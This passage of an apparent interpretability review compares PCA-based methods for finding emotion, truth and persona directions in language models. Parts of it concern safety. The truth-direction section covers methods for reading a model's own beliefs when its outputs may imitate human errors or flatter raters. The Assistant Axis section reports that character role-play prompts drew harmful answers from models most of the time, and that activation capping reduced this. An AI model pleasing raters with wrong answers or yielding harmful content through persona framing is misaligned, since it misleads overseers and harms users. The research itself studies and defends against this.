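| Probe accuracy, film reviews | 81.9% | 81.8% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
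| Probe accuracy, tweets | 88.7% | 88.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Steering response, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.342 | 1.208 |
| Steering response, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.276 | 1.214 |

Cleaning greatly improved emotion detection, valence alignment and steering, which all use the vectors as they are. It slightly lowered the trained probe's accuracy in all four comparisons.

A trained classifier can remove an unwanted component by itself. Suppose a text has sentiment s and a component p along the dominant direction, and its raw joy and sadness scores are s + 10p and −s + 10p. Neither score is much use alone, because p dominates both, but a classifier can easily learn to subtract the second from the first, which gives 2s. Similarly, Liu and colleagues saw that the choice of method for cleaning word vectors mattered less once a trained network used the vectors.

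Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers to correct the models' sentiment judgements, using the emotion scores as extra inputs. Accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between raw and cleaned scores, including on 20,000 Amazon reviews that the classifiers had not trained on.

The steering response was 3.5 to 8 times as large with the cleaned valence vector as with the raw one. The cleaned vector always had a larger effect than any of 50 random directions, while the raw vector never had a larger effect than the strongest of them. Every steering vector had the same length, so when a raw vector points mostly along the dominant component, little of its length represents sentiment.

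By a rough estimate, the cleaning removed more than 80% of the raw valence vector's squared length in both the smaller and the larger model. The estimate assumes that the sentiment direction is perpendicular to the removed component. The cosine similarity between the raw and cleaned valence vectors then equals the raw vector's alignment with the sentiment direction divided by the cleaned vector's. This ratio is about 0.1 in the smaller model and 0.25 to 0.4 in the larger one. In Gemma, the same 50% rule removed only 18% of the variance.

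### Ablation with energy-matched controls

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the models' sentiment judgements depend on the subspace spanned by the eight emotion vectors. This subspace has at most seven dimensions because the vectors add up to zero. They projected it out of the activations while the model ran, once for the raw vectors and once for the cleaned ones, and compared the damage with that from removing random seven-dimensional subspaces.

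A random subspace is a weak control because activations barely extend into it. Khan and colleagues measured the size of each intervention by its energy, the average over a text's tokens of

‖h′ − h‖² / ‖h‖²,

where h is the original activation and h′ the altered one. In the smaller model, removing the raw emotion subspace changed 4.66% of the energy, removing the cleaned one changed 6.70%, and removing a random one changed only 0.77%. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10%, 3.93% and 0.35%. An emotion subspace could do more damage simply because removing it changes the activations more.

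To correct for this, the researchers removed only a fraction β of the activation's component in the emotion subspace:

h′ = h − βQQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The energy is proportional to β², so the two interventions match when

β = √(random energy / emotion energy).

For the smaller model's raw vectors, the average figures give β = √(0.77/4.66), or about 0.41. Khan and colleagues chose β separately for each text and repeated the comparison with 50 random subspaces.

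The table shows the accuracy lost after full removal, and the extra loss compared with random removal at matched energy, both in percentage points.

| Model, texts | Full removal, raw | Full removal, cleaned | Matched, raw | Matched, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 3B, film reviews | 4.17 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 | 8.67 | 2.39 | 2.23 |
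| 3B, tweets | 9.67 | 7.00 | 1.10 | 1.19 |

Fully removing the raw subspace did more damage than fully removing the cleaned one in every row. This does not necessarily mean that the model uses the component that cleaning takes out, because in the larger model, removing the raw subspace also changed twice as much energy. At matched energy, removing either subspace did almost the same damage on tweets. The comparison for film reviews is less direct because the full and matched tests used different samples.

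The evidence that the emotion subspace matters at all is moderate. After correction for eight comparisons, all four matched effects on tweets were statistically significant, but none of those on film reviews were. A stricter method found clear effects only for the smaller model on tweets. The random subspaces are also a weak baseline. They match the size of the change, but they consist mostly of directions along which the activations hardly vary, which the model may hardly use. Subspaces built from the activations' own principal components would be a harder test. Even if the emotion subspace passed that test, the damage might come from losing general sentiment information, since the subspace contains 40% to 67% of the sentiment direction.

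These ablations also provide little evidence about the role of massive activations, because the researchers altered only the tokens of the text being classified. The first token of the surrounding prompt kept its large values.

### Smaller neutral sets

Other researchers have cleaned emotion vectors this way with far less neutral text. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) used nine stories per emotion and 40 neutral stories to study two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. With so few texts, the top components can easily reflect the topics of a handful of stories.

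Their formula also doesn't subtract the mean across emotions, so the individual vectors keep whatever all the stories have in common. This doesn't change the principal components of the set, because PCA subtracts the mean anyway.

PC1's correlation with valence peaked at 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model tested and the model that wrote the stories. The writer mattered more for arousal. PC2's correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 with Apertus's stories, but rose above 0.4 in both tested models with Gemma's. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues about arousal. Each writer also produced the neutral stories used for cleaning. If Apertus's neutral stories varied more in calmness, the cleaning would have removed more arousal, which could also explain the difference. Comparing raw and cleaned vectors for each set of stories would help to distinguish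 these explanations.

PC1 did not track valence in every layer. In Apertus-8B with Gemma's stories, its correlation with valence stayed between 0.089 and 0.095 from layer 2 to layer 15. The correlation may have been so constant because one large direction dominated the emotion vectors and passed through these layers almost unchanged, as massive activations do. If so, the cleaning had failed to remove that direction.

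*Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta et al., 2026) compared real legal depositions with simulated ones using vectors for 23 emotions, cleaned with components from 250 neutral stories. The correct emotion ranked 3.9th on average, compared with 12th by chance. This is decent evidence that the vectors detect emotions, but it doesn't show that the cleaning helped. That would require the average rank with the uncleaned vectors, which might be just as good.

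The same problem affects a pain direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg extracted from 25 models and cleaned with the 50% rule. According to Hollowell's follow-up, the cleaned direction separated painful sentences from controls with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. These scores do not show that the raw direction would have scored lower.

### Tests of the removed part

The components that cleaning removed clearly distorted measurements in the Qwen models but had little effect in Gemma 2 27B. Comparing raw and cleaned vectors reveals much less about what these components represent than about their effect. Hollowell's follow-up suggests they represent word frequency, length and formatting, but adds "we did not measure what they contain".

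One missing test is to train a probe to predict emotion from the removed components alone. If the probe performed well on texts matched for length and format, the cleaning would be discarding information about emotion. Steering with only the removed part of a vector would show whether that part can influence the model's emotional tone. The weak effect of the raw valence vector in Qwen suggests that the dominant component has little influence on sentiment in that model, but Khan and colleagues did not steer with the component separately.

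The published comparisons also don't test the choice of neutral text. A researcher could clean the same emotion vectors with components from calm dialogues, from urgent ones and from a mixture of both. If the mixture removed much more arousal than either type alone, variation in calmness would be the likely cause. The 50% threshold needs a similar check in models where no single component dominates.

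The easiest test needs no new model runs, because Hollowell has released the raw and cleaned vectors for all 171 emotions and all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. Anyone could subtract the cleaned vectors from the raw ones, run PCA on the differences and check whether the leading components correlate with human ratings of valence or arousal.

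## The search for a truth direction without labels

The researchers who built emotion vectors knew which emotion each story belonged to. Labels for truth can be harder to get, because a model may be able to answer questions that people cannot. The model's output can't be relied on either, because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their mistakes, and one trained to please human raters may make errors that the raters miss. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for truth in the activations without using labels. In its simplest form, their approach removes one obvious nuisance and treats the most prominent remaining direction as truth.

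### Contrast pairs

Burns and colleagues turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, called a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both and record the activation at the last token, φ⁺ for the yes version and φ⁻ for the no version. Most of what the model represents about cats is the same in both, so it cancels in the difference φ⁺ − φ⁻. The difference still reflects the wording of the answer and whether the text is true.

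The wording is likely to dominate, because the activation comes from the answer token. Suppose one coordinate is 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", and another is 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. If the right answer is yes, the activations are (10, 1) and (−10, −1), and their difference is (20, 2). If the right answer is no, the difference is (20, −2). As in the earlier two-number example, the large coordinate makes the differences nearly the same for all questions, whatever their answers.

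Burns and colleagues remove the effect of the wording by subtracting the mean of all yes activations from each yes activation, and the mean of all no activations from each no activation. If both answers are right equally often, the means in the example are (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The differences then become (0, 2) and (0, −2), which depend only on which answer is right.

This depends on how evenly the right answers are split between yes and no. If yes is right for 90% of the questions, the mean of the yes activations is (10, 0.8). Subtracting it leaves 0.2 on the truth coordinate when yes is right and −1.8 when it is wrong. The variance along that coordinate is then 0.36, compared with 1 for an even split, so another feature can more easily have a larger variance. If yes is always right, subtracting the mean removes truth along with the wording. *Discovering Latent Knowledge* used only balanced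 datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced ones can make the method fail.

The failure is less regular than the example suggests. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems. Probes trained only on correct solutions did much worse than those trained on a balanced set, as expected, but probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well or better. Perhaps the model represents truth more strongly for some solutions than for others, in which case subtracting a constant would not remove all of the truth signal.

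### The consistency loss and the top component

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the main method of Burns and colleagues, trains a probe

p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b),

where φ̃(x) is the activation after the subtraction, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and θ and b are learned. The output should be the probability that text x is true. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

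[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The left term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would achieve that, so the right term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two towards 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A simpler variant runs PCA on the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and answers each question by the sign of its projection onto PC1. Neither method determines which sign means yes. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one, so their evaluation uses the labels for this one choice.

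They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Zero-shot prompting takes the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, and calibration shifts the cutoff so that both answers are chosen equally often.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
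|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Classifier trained on labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the model's own answers by four points without using labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt for the model UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model rather than prompted it to imitate errors.

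The top component came within about a point of CCS, although it does not use the idea that probabilities should add up to 1. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, concluded that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) later trained probes on Llama-2-7B with only one of the two loss terms. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence loss alone gave average accuracies of 81% to 100%, and the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. A linear probe can only be confident if the activations spread widely along its direction, so the confidence loss favours directions with high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with that loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with PC1. Much of CCS's success therefore comes from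 finding a dominant direction.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss by itself does not single out truth.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. If the probe returns p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A probe can therefore get a perfect score by checking only whether each question contains an even number of letters.

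In a further theorem, Farquhar and colleagues take an existing probe and reverse its answers to any chosen questions, for instance by changing (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8). The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence loss would change, because it only rewards probabilities near 0, so they use a symmetric version that also rewards probabilities near 1. With this version, for any probe and any pattern of answers, some probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

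Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe cannot count letters, for example, unless the activations contain the count in a suitable form. Experiments are needed to determine which feature the probe finds in practice.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS, PCA and k-means clustering (an algorithm that sorts points into groups) on three models. They trained each method from 50 random starting points. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model.

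In the simplest experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Without the extra words, all three methods identified a review's sentiment well. With them, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. PCA, k-means and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews by the added word, with 100% accuracy.

A more realistic version introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. The researchers chose her opinion of each review at random and stated it in the prompt. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one in the answer, so the result does not prove that it represents her beliefs.

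In another experiment, the prompt only implied what Alice would say. The task was to pick the topic of a text, and worked examples showed Alice avoiding the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, although they did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

The distractions did not always produce the dominant direction. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to the topic task, Chinchilla's PC1 still followed the correct answer and PC2 followed the word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to state her opinion several times before the effect was clear. A classifier trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers.

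An added word can have an effect that the subtraction doesn't remove, even though the word appears in both texts of a pair. Anything it adds equally to both activations cancels, but it can also change how far apart the yes and no versions lie. Suppose the wording coordinate is ±12 when the prompt ends in "Banana" and ±8 when it ends in "Shed". The group means are still ±10, so after subtracting them, the difference between the two versions is (4, ±2) for "Banana" and (−4, ±2) for "Shed". The added word accounts for 80% of the variance in these differences and truth for 20%, so what remains of the wording nuisance is now the dominant direction.

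As a remedy, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed clustering the pairs and then normalising each cluster separately. In this example, if the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", the subtraction removes 12 in one and 8 in the other, leaving only truth.

Cluster normalisation does not help when the prompt changes how the model represents the answer. On a set of general claims, the top-component method with cluster normalisation scored 66% with a default prompt and 79% with either of two alternatives. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar sensitivity on questions about common misconceptions, where telling the model to interpret each question literally improved the results. Without labels, a researcher cannot tell which prompt gives the better probe.

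### When truth is not the first component

If the most prominent direction after the subtraction is another nuisance, we could remove that too and look at the next one, but Schouten and Bloem's results show that it would be hard to know when to stop. They measured how well each principal component of the differences separates true from false in Llama-2-7B, using activations from the full stop after the answer.

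| Dataset | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | CCS, median | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87% | 51% | 52% | 49% | 88% | 89% |
| Cities and countries | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 98% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 93% | 93% |
| Comparisons | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 92% | 93% |

Removing the top component would leave truth as the largest remaining component for cities and Amazon reviews, but would delete it for film reviews. The comparisons would require removing three components. Finding the right number requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid.

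The last column shows a better criterion. For a direction u, PCA maximises the sum over all pairs of

(u · x⁺ − u · x⁻)² = (u · x⁺)² + (u · x⁻)² − 2(u · x⁺)(u · x⁻),

where x⁺ and x⁻ stand for the centred activations. The two squared terms reward any direction with high variance. Schouten and Bloem keep only the last term, which is positive when the two members of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero. Their method therefore looks for a direction that separates the pairs, even if another direction has more variance.

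This cannot help if the pairs also differ consistently in something else. In the COPA dataset, the task is to choose which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The top direction on COPA tracked whether the option was pleasant or unpleasant, while the next one identified the right answer with 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem could tell without labels that there might be a problem, because two directions stood out instead of one, but they had to read the examples to find out what each direction meant.

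### Truth directions on other statements

More recent tests suggest that truth directions exist but depend on the layer and the type of statement. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used labeled statements about animals to train several types of probe. All of them reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 on the same network with random weights, so the direction they found came from the network's training.

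A direction can separate true from false statements almost perfectly on one dataset and still represent something other than truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained with labels on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of those statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers onward worked on both kinds of statement.

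The early direction probably tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not". For statements without a negation, this is the same as truth. Schouten and Bloem found related directions in Llama-2-7B by comparing four versions of each claim about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. One direction tracked truth, another tracked whether the claim would be true without its negation, and a third tracked whether a negation was present.

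### Later methods and the same problem

Newer work on getting answers from a model without labels, called unsupervised elicitation, often doesn't search for a direction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) presents internal coherence maximisation, which searches for a set of true/false labels that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. According to Canavan and colleagues, fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on correct ones when the training set is small.

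Wen and colleagues' method still depends on what is prominent to the model. They tested it on pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model about this preference, and it did no better than guessing.

Canavan and colleagues repeated the distraction experiments with newer methods and more natural data, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a maths problem included a statement that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution. But extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

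They also used LIAR, a collection of political statements in which factual accuracy is unrelated to political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. On a set of online comments, the answers to a prompt about sexual content mostly matched toxicity at least as well as sexual content. These distractions were already in the data, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had added theirs.

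### Choosing among candidates

*How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022) defends the general approach. Burns argues that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones because labels become less reliable as questions get harder, while truth should remain useful to the model and keep a recognisable structure. He accepts that a search may find other truth-like features, but expects so few that researchers could list them and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different groups and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own.

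Varied datasets should help exclude some candidates. For example, pleasantness may separate the answers in COPA, but it won't distinguish right from wrong sums. Burns and colleagues found that a probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, compared with 71.2% for probes trained on each dataset separately and 71.5% for a probe trained on all ten at once. This is decent evidence that the direction isn't specific to one task. However, what a typical person would answer is also consistent across tasks, and it agrees with the truth on most easy questions.

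Mixing datasets can also create a dominant direction. Canavan and colleagues combined maths solutions with political opinions, and some unsupervised methods learned to tell maths from politics. Normalising each dataset separately, as Burns and colleagues did for each prompt, would reduce this risk.

Another option is to find candidates without labels and use a few labels from an easier task to choose among them. Canavan and colleagues tried this with the first 128 or 256 principal components of the differences. They measured each component's AUROC on simple labelled comparisons and gave it a weight proportional to

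exp((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1).

A component with an AUROC of 0.95 gets 90 times the weight of one at chance, but 127 components at chance still have more weight in total. Combinations of principal components were the only methods that favoured accuracy over political leaning on LIAR. They failed on the online comments, where they still favoured toxicity.

Labels from an easy task can also train a probe without an unsupervised step. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of computer commands, some malicious. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained only on the labelled comparisons reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 in the 8B version.

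## The leading component of personas and of answer format

Researchers looking for a representation of truth chose the concept first and hoped that the leading component would represent it. Researchers can also compute the leading component first and name it after whatever it separates. The component is then the finding, as valence was for emotion vectors. Barez and colleagues mention a similar early use of PCA. In 1991 Elman applied it to a small network that read sentences word by word, to follow how the activations moved as each word came in.

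Developers train a language model to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but the model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how the model's activations differ between characters and where the usual Assistant lies among them.

### Collecting role vectors

They studied three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, write a list of 275 roles, such as "consultant", "bard" and "ghost". Write five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each role, and 240 questions to ask all of them.
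2. Have the model answer every question under every system prompt, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
3. Have another language model sort the answers into those that fully play the role, those in which the model shows traits of the role but still calls itself an AI, and those that don't play it.
4. Average the middle-layer residual stream over the answers' tokens, with separate averages for full and partial role-play. Drop any group with fewer than ten answers.
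5. Subtract the mean of these role vectors and run PCA on them.

This produced 377 to 463 vectors per model. Four components covered 70% of their variance in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were towards one end of PC1, and evaluators, reviewers and analysts were towards the other. To compare models, Lu and colleagues measured each role's cosine similarity with a component and correlated these values between models.

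| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | near 0 |

They then located the default Assistant on these components, using its answers to the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none. On a scale from 0 (the lowest role) to 1 (the highest), the Assistant was 0.03 from one end of PC1, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the other nine top components. Since the PCA did not include the default Assistant, this is good evidence that PC1 is related to the Assistant.

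### Role averages and raw activations

PC1 of a set of role averages is a different object from PC1 of raw token activations. The covariance of the raw activations is the sum of two parts:

total covariance = covariance between role averages + average covariance within roles.

PCA on raw activations uses variation both between and within roles, while PCA on role averages uses almost only the variation between roles. Averaging cancels most of the variation within each role.

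Suppose the average activation of an answer is (r, e), where r is +1 for half of the roles and −1 for the others, and e depends on the answer's wording and has a variance of 100. In PCA on single answers, PC1 is the wording axis, with 99% of the variance. Averaging n independent answers from the same role leaves r unchanged and reduces the variance of e to 100/n. With 1,200 answers, the variance of e is 0.08, so PC1 is the role axis, with 92% of the variance. With ten answers, the minimum that Lu and colleagues accepted, the variance of e is 10 and PC1 is still the wording axis.

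The PC1 of role averages is also unlikely to be the massive-activation component that Delisle and Tan bypassed, because the averages cover only answer tokens and leave out the first token of the text.

On 18,777 Assistant responses from a chat dataset, the components of persona space explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. A component can therefore dominate the role averages but account for much less of the variance in the model's activations during ordinary use.

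Averaging only cancels what is unrelated to the role. If the model writes in verse whenever it plays a bard, the bard vector will include that style, so PC1 may partly reflect writing style. Lu and colleagues gave the answers to Gemma's base version, which has no assistant training, and computed the role vectors again. Each role's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, and the similarity between the two PC1s was 0.93. They infer that the main persona axes exist before assistant training. But the base model was reading finished answers, so the agreement would also be high if PC1 tracked their style.

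### How the choice of roles shapes the result

The formula f(1 − f)S² for massive activations implies that a feature shared by half of the roles adds about five times as much variance as an equally strong feature found in one role in twenty. Including many ghosts, prophets and tricksters in the list therefore increases the variance from the contrast between fantastical and professional characters. On a list of professions alone, PC1 might separate technical jobs from caring ones. All three models received the same roles and questions, so their agreement on PC1 shows that they represent this list similarly, but not that another list would give the same component.

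The method also builds some variation in Assistant-likeness into the data. The 275 roles produce 377 vectors in Llama and 463 in Qwen, so at least 102 roles must appear twice in Llama and at least 188 in Qwen. For each of these roles, one vector comes from answers in which the model still calls itself an AI and the other from answers in which it doesn't, so the two differ in how closely the model resembles the Assistant. Running PCA on the fully role-played vectors alone would show how much this variation affects the leading component.

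Lu and colleagues also tried a substantially different dataset, with 240 character traits in place of roles. Each trait vector is the model's average activation when it shows the trait minus its average activation when it avoids the trait. PC1 ran from traits like "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to ones like "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter", and correlations between models were above 0.81. This is decent support for the Assistant interpretation, although it relies on a judgement about which traits sound like an assistant.

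The pattern did not hold in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B. PC1 of its role vectors did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from others, and the default Assistant was not at either end.

### A difference of means as the axis

Because PC1 can represent different things in different models, Lu and colleagues used labels to define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all fully role-played vectors. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 in every layer. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the two are clearly related. Still, a cosine of 0.71 means only about half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1.

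To test whether the models use the axis, the researchers steered them along it. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. With a system prompt to act as a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name and developer, but after steering, it introduced itself as "Alex Carter", a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often led to mystical, theatrical prose.

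The Alex Carter answer counts against the idea that the axis represents only style, because it is written in plain prose but has a different speaker.

The axis also affects safety. One test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would agree to a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the request came without the character. Steering towards the Assistant significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

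### Activation capping

Ordinary steering shifts every activation, including those that are already typical of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore also tried a correction that only applies below a threshold τ:

h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. If τ is 5 and an activation's component along v is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the component to 5. If the component is 7, nothing changes. They call this activation capping, although it sets a minimum.

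The researchers set the threshold τ to the 25th percentile of the values in the 912,000 answers they had generated to map personas and traits, which is roughly the Assistant's average. Capping at eight of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and threshold using these same evaluations, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

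Steering along PC1, the direction with the most variance, worked about as well as steering along the difference of means, but capping along PC1 prevented fewer harmful answers in both models.

When a first request moved Qwen away from the Assistant end of the axis, the model was more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis measures distance from the Assistant rather than harmfulness, since "angel" and "demon" prompts moved the activations about equally far and the demon gave more harmful answers.

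These experiments show that the axis has causal influence, but they don't compare it with other directions. Lu and colleagues did not steer with PC2 or PC3, and they acknowledge that their interpretations of those components would need such tests. They also report no results for random directions. Pushing a model hard along many other directions might also loosen its usual identity.

### Answer format in a Llama 2 model

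There is much less evidence for a claim about how a model phrases its answers. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that change most during fine-tuning and found that they tend to be the layers where activations already differ most from those of neighbouring layers. One such layer is layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Around that layer, the top component stayed almost the same, while the space spanned by the top three components changed sharply.

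To find out what these components do, they collected the activation at the last token of each question and computed the principal components of these activations. They then removed the top K components at layer 12 by mean ablation and let the model continue.

The experiment used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science, with random sampling turned off so that any change in the answer had to come from the removal.

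In the main example from Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, removing one component made the model drop its usual format and answer directly. Removing three made it discuss each option and assess whether it was valid. Removing ten had little further effect. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answer. They conclude that the top component mainly determines the response format, while the other two help condense reasoning into a conclusion.

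They present three worked examples, one of which hardly supports the claim about format. For a question about where humans survive most easily, the original answer began "Based on the instruction, the answer is (C) a town", and the answer without the top component began "Based on the instruction provided, the correct answer is (C) a town". In the remaining example, about the part of the body that senses visual things, removing one component shortened the opening to "D: cornea", and removing three made the model explain why each other option was wrong.

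They also measured the effect of removing the top component on a larger set of questions, but do not say how many. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of the answers. Stock phrases such as "Sure! Here is the response" changed in 62% of cases, 21% had other rephrasing, and 17% of the answers were identical to the originals. They do not give corresponding percentages for removing three components, so the claim about reasoning depends on the examples.

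The top-ten removal and the other layers are useful controls, but neither shows what an arbitrary change of similar size would do at layer 12. A language model writes one token at a time, so a small disturbance can change the first word and then the whole opening. Removing a random direction might therefore also produce many rephrased answers with the same meaning. Removing the second and third components without the top one would test their role more directly. So would removing three lower-ranked components with matched energy, as Khan and colleagues did for emotion subspaces.

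The choice of tokens may also explain part of the result. At the last token of a question, the model predicts the first word of its answer. Much of the variation there could easily concern how the answer begins, even if format accounts for little of the variation elsewhere in the text.

### PCA as a way to find concepts

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether a top component tends to represent a concept of interest. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they generated 72 training texts that contain it and 72 that don't. The PCA method subtracts the mean from the token activations of the texts with the concept and uses PC1 as the concept's direction. A variant randomly pairs the activations, scales each pair's difference to length 1 and runs PCA on the differences.

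The detection score in the table is the AUROC. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
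| PCA on random differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA was far worse than the difference of means at both detection and steering in all four layers. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA, so labels alone do not guarantee a good steering direction. Wu and colleagues still find PCA's detection score impressive for a method that does not learn from the contrast between the two kinds of text.

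A variation on the two-number example shows why PCA does badly here. Suppose texts with the concept have activations (10a, 1) and texts without it have (10a, −1), where a is +1 or −1 independently of the concept. If PCA uses only the texts with the concept, subtracting their mean leaves (10a, 0). This removes the concept, which was the same in all of them, so PC1 is the irrelevant axis. Including the other texts doesn't help much, because the variance is then 1 along the concept's axis and 100 along the irrelevant one. Wu and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between using only the texts with the concept and using all of them. The difference between the two groups' means is (0, 2), which lies exactly along the concept's axis.

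*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the benchmark's low ranking of SAEs, arguing that they can outperform simple baselines. A better result for SAEs would not narrow the gap between PCA and the difference of means.

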